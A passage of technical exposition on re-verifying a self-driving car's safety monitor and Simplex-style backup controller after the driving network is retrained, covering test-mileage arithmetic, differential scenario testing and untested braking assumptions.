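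Measuring coverage again takes a lot of driving. As in the earlier calculation for joint failures, supporting a claim of 99 per cent coverage takes about 300 dangerous errors, which must now come from the new network. At one error in 1,000 hours, that means 300,000 hours of driving. A test fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need a month, or two months if retraining halved the error rate. A manufacturer that updates its network every few weeks could not finish on the road before the next update and would have to rely largely on simulation.

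Engineers can also look for the new, undetected errors that make retraining dangerous by running the old and new pairs through the same scenarios and examining every case in which only the new pair crashes. This is a good way to reject a bad update early, but passing this test does not establish a coverage figure, because the scenarios may not include the situations in which the new network fails.

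Guarantees that hold for any controller are especially valuable when a network changes often. The Simplex proof is the main example, but its assumptions about the machine and its surroundings still need checking after each change. If the old network always slowed down in rain, engineers may have tested the assumed braking rate only at low speeds on wet roads. A retrained network that drives faster in rain doesn't change the proof, but the backup may then have to brake at wet-road speeds where nobody has tested that rate.
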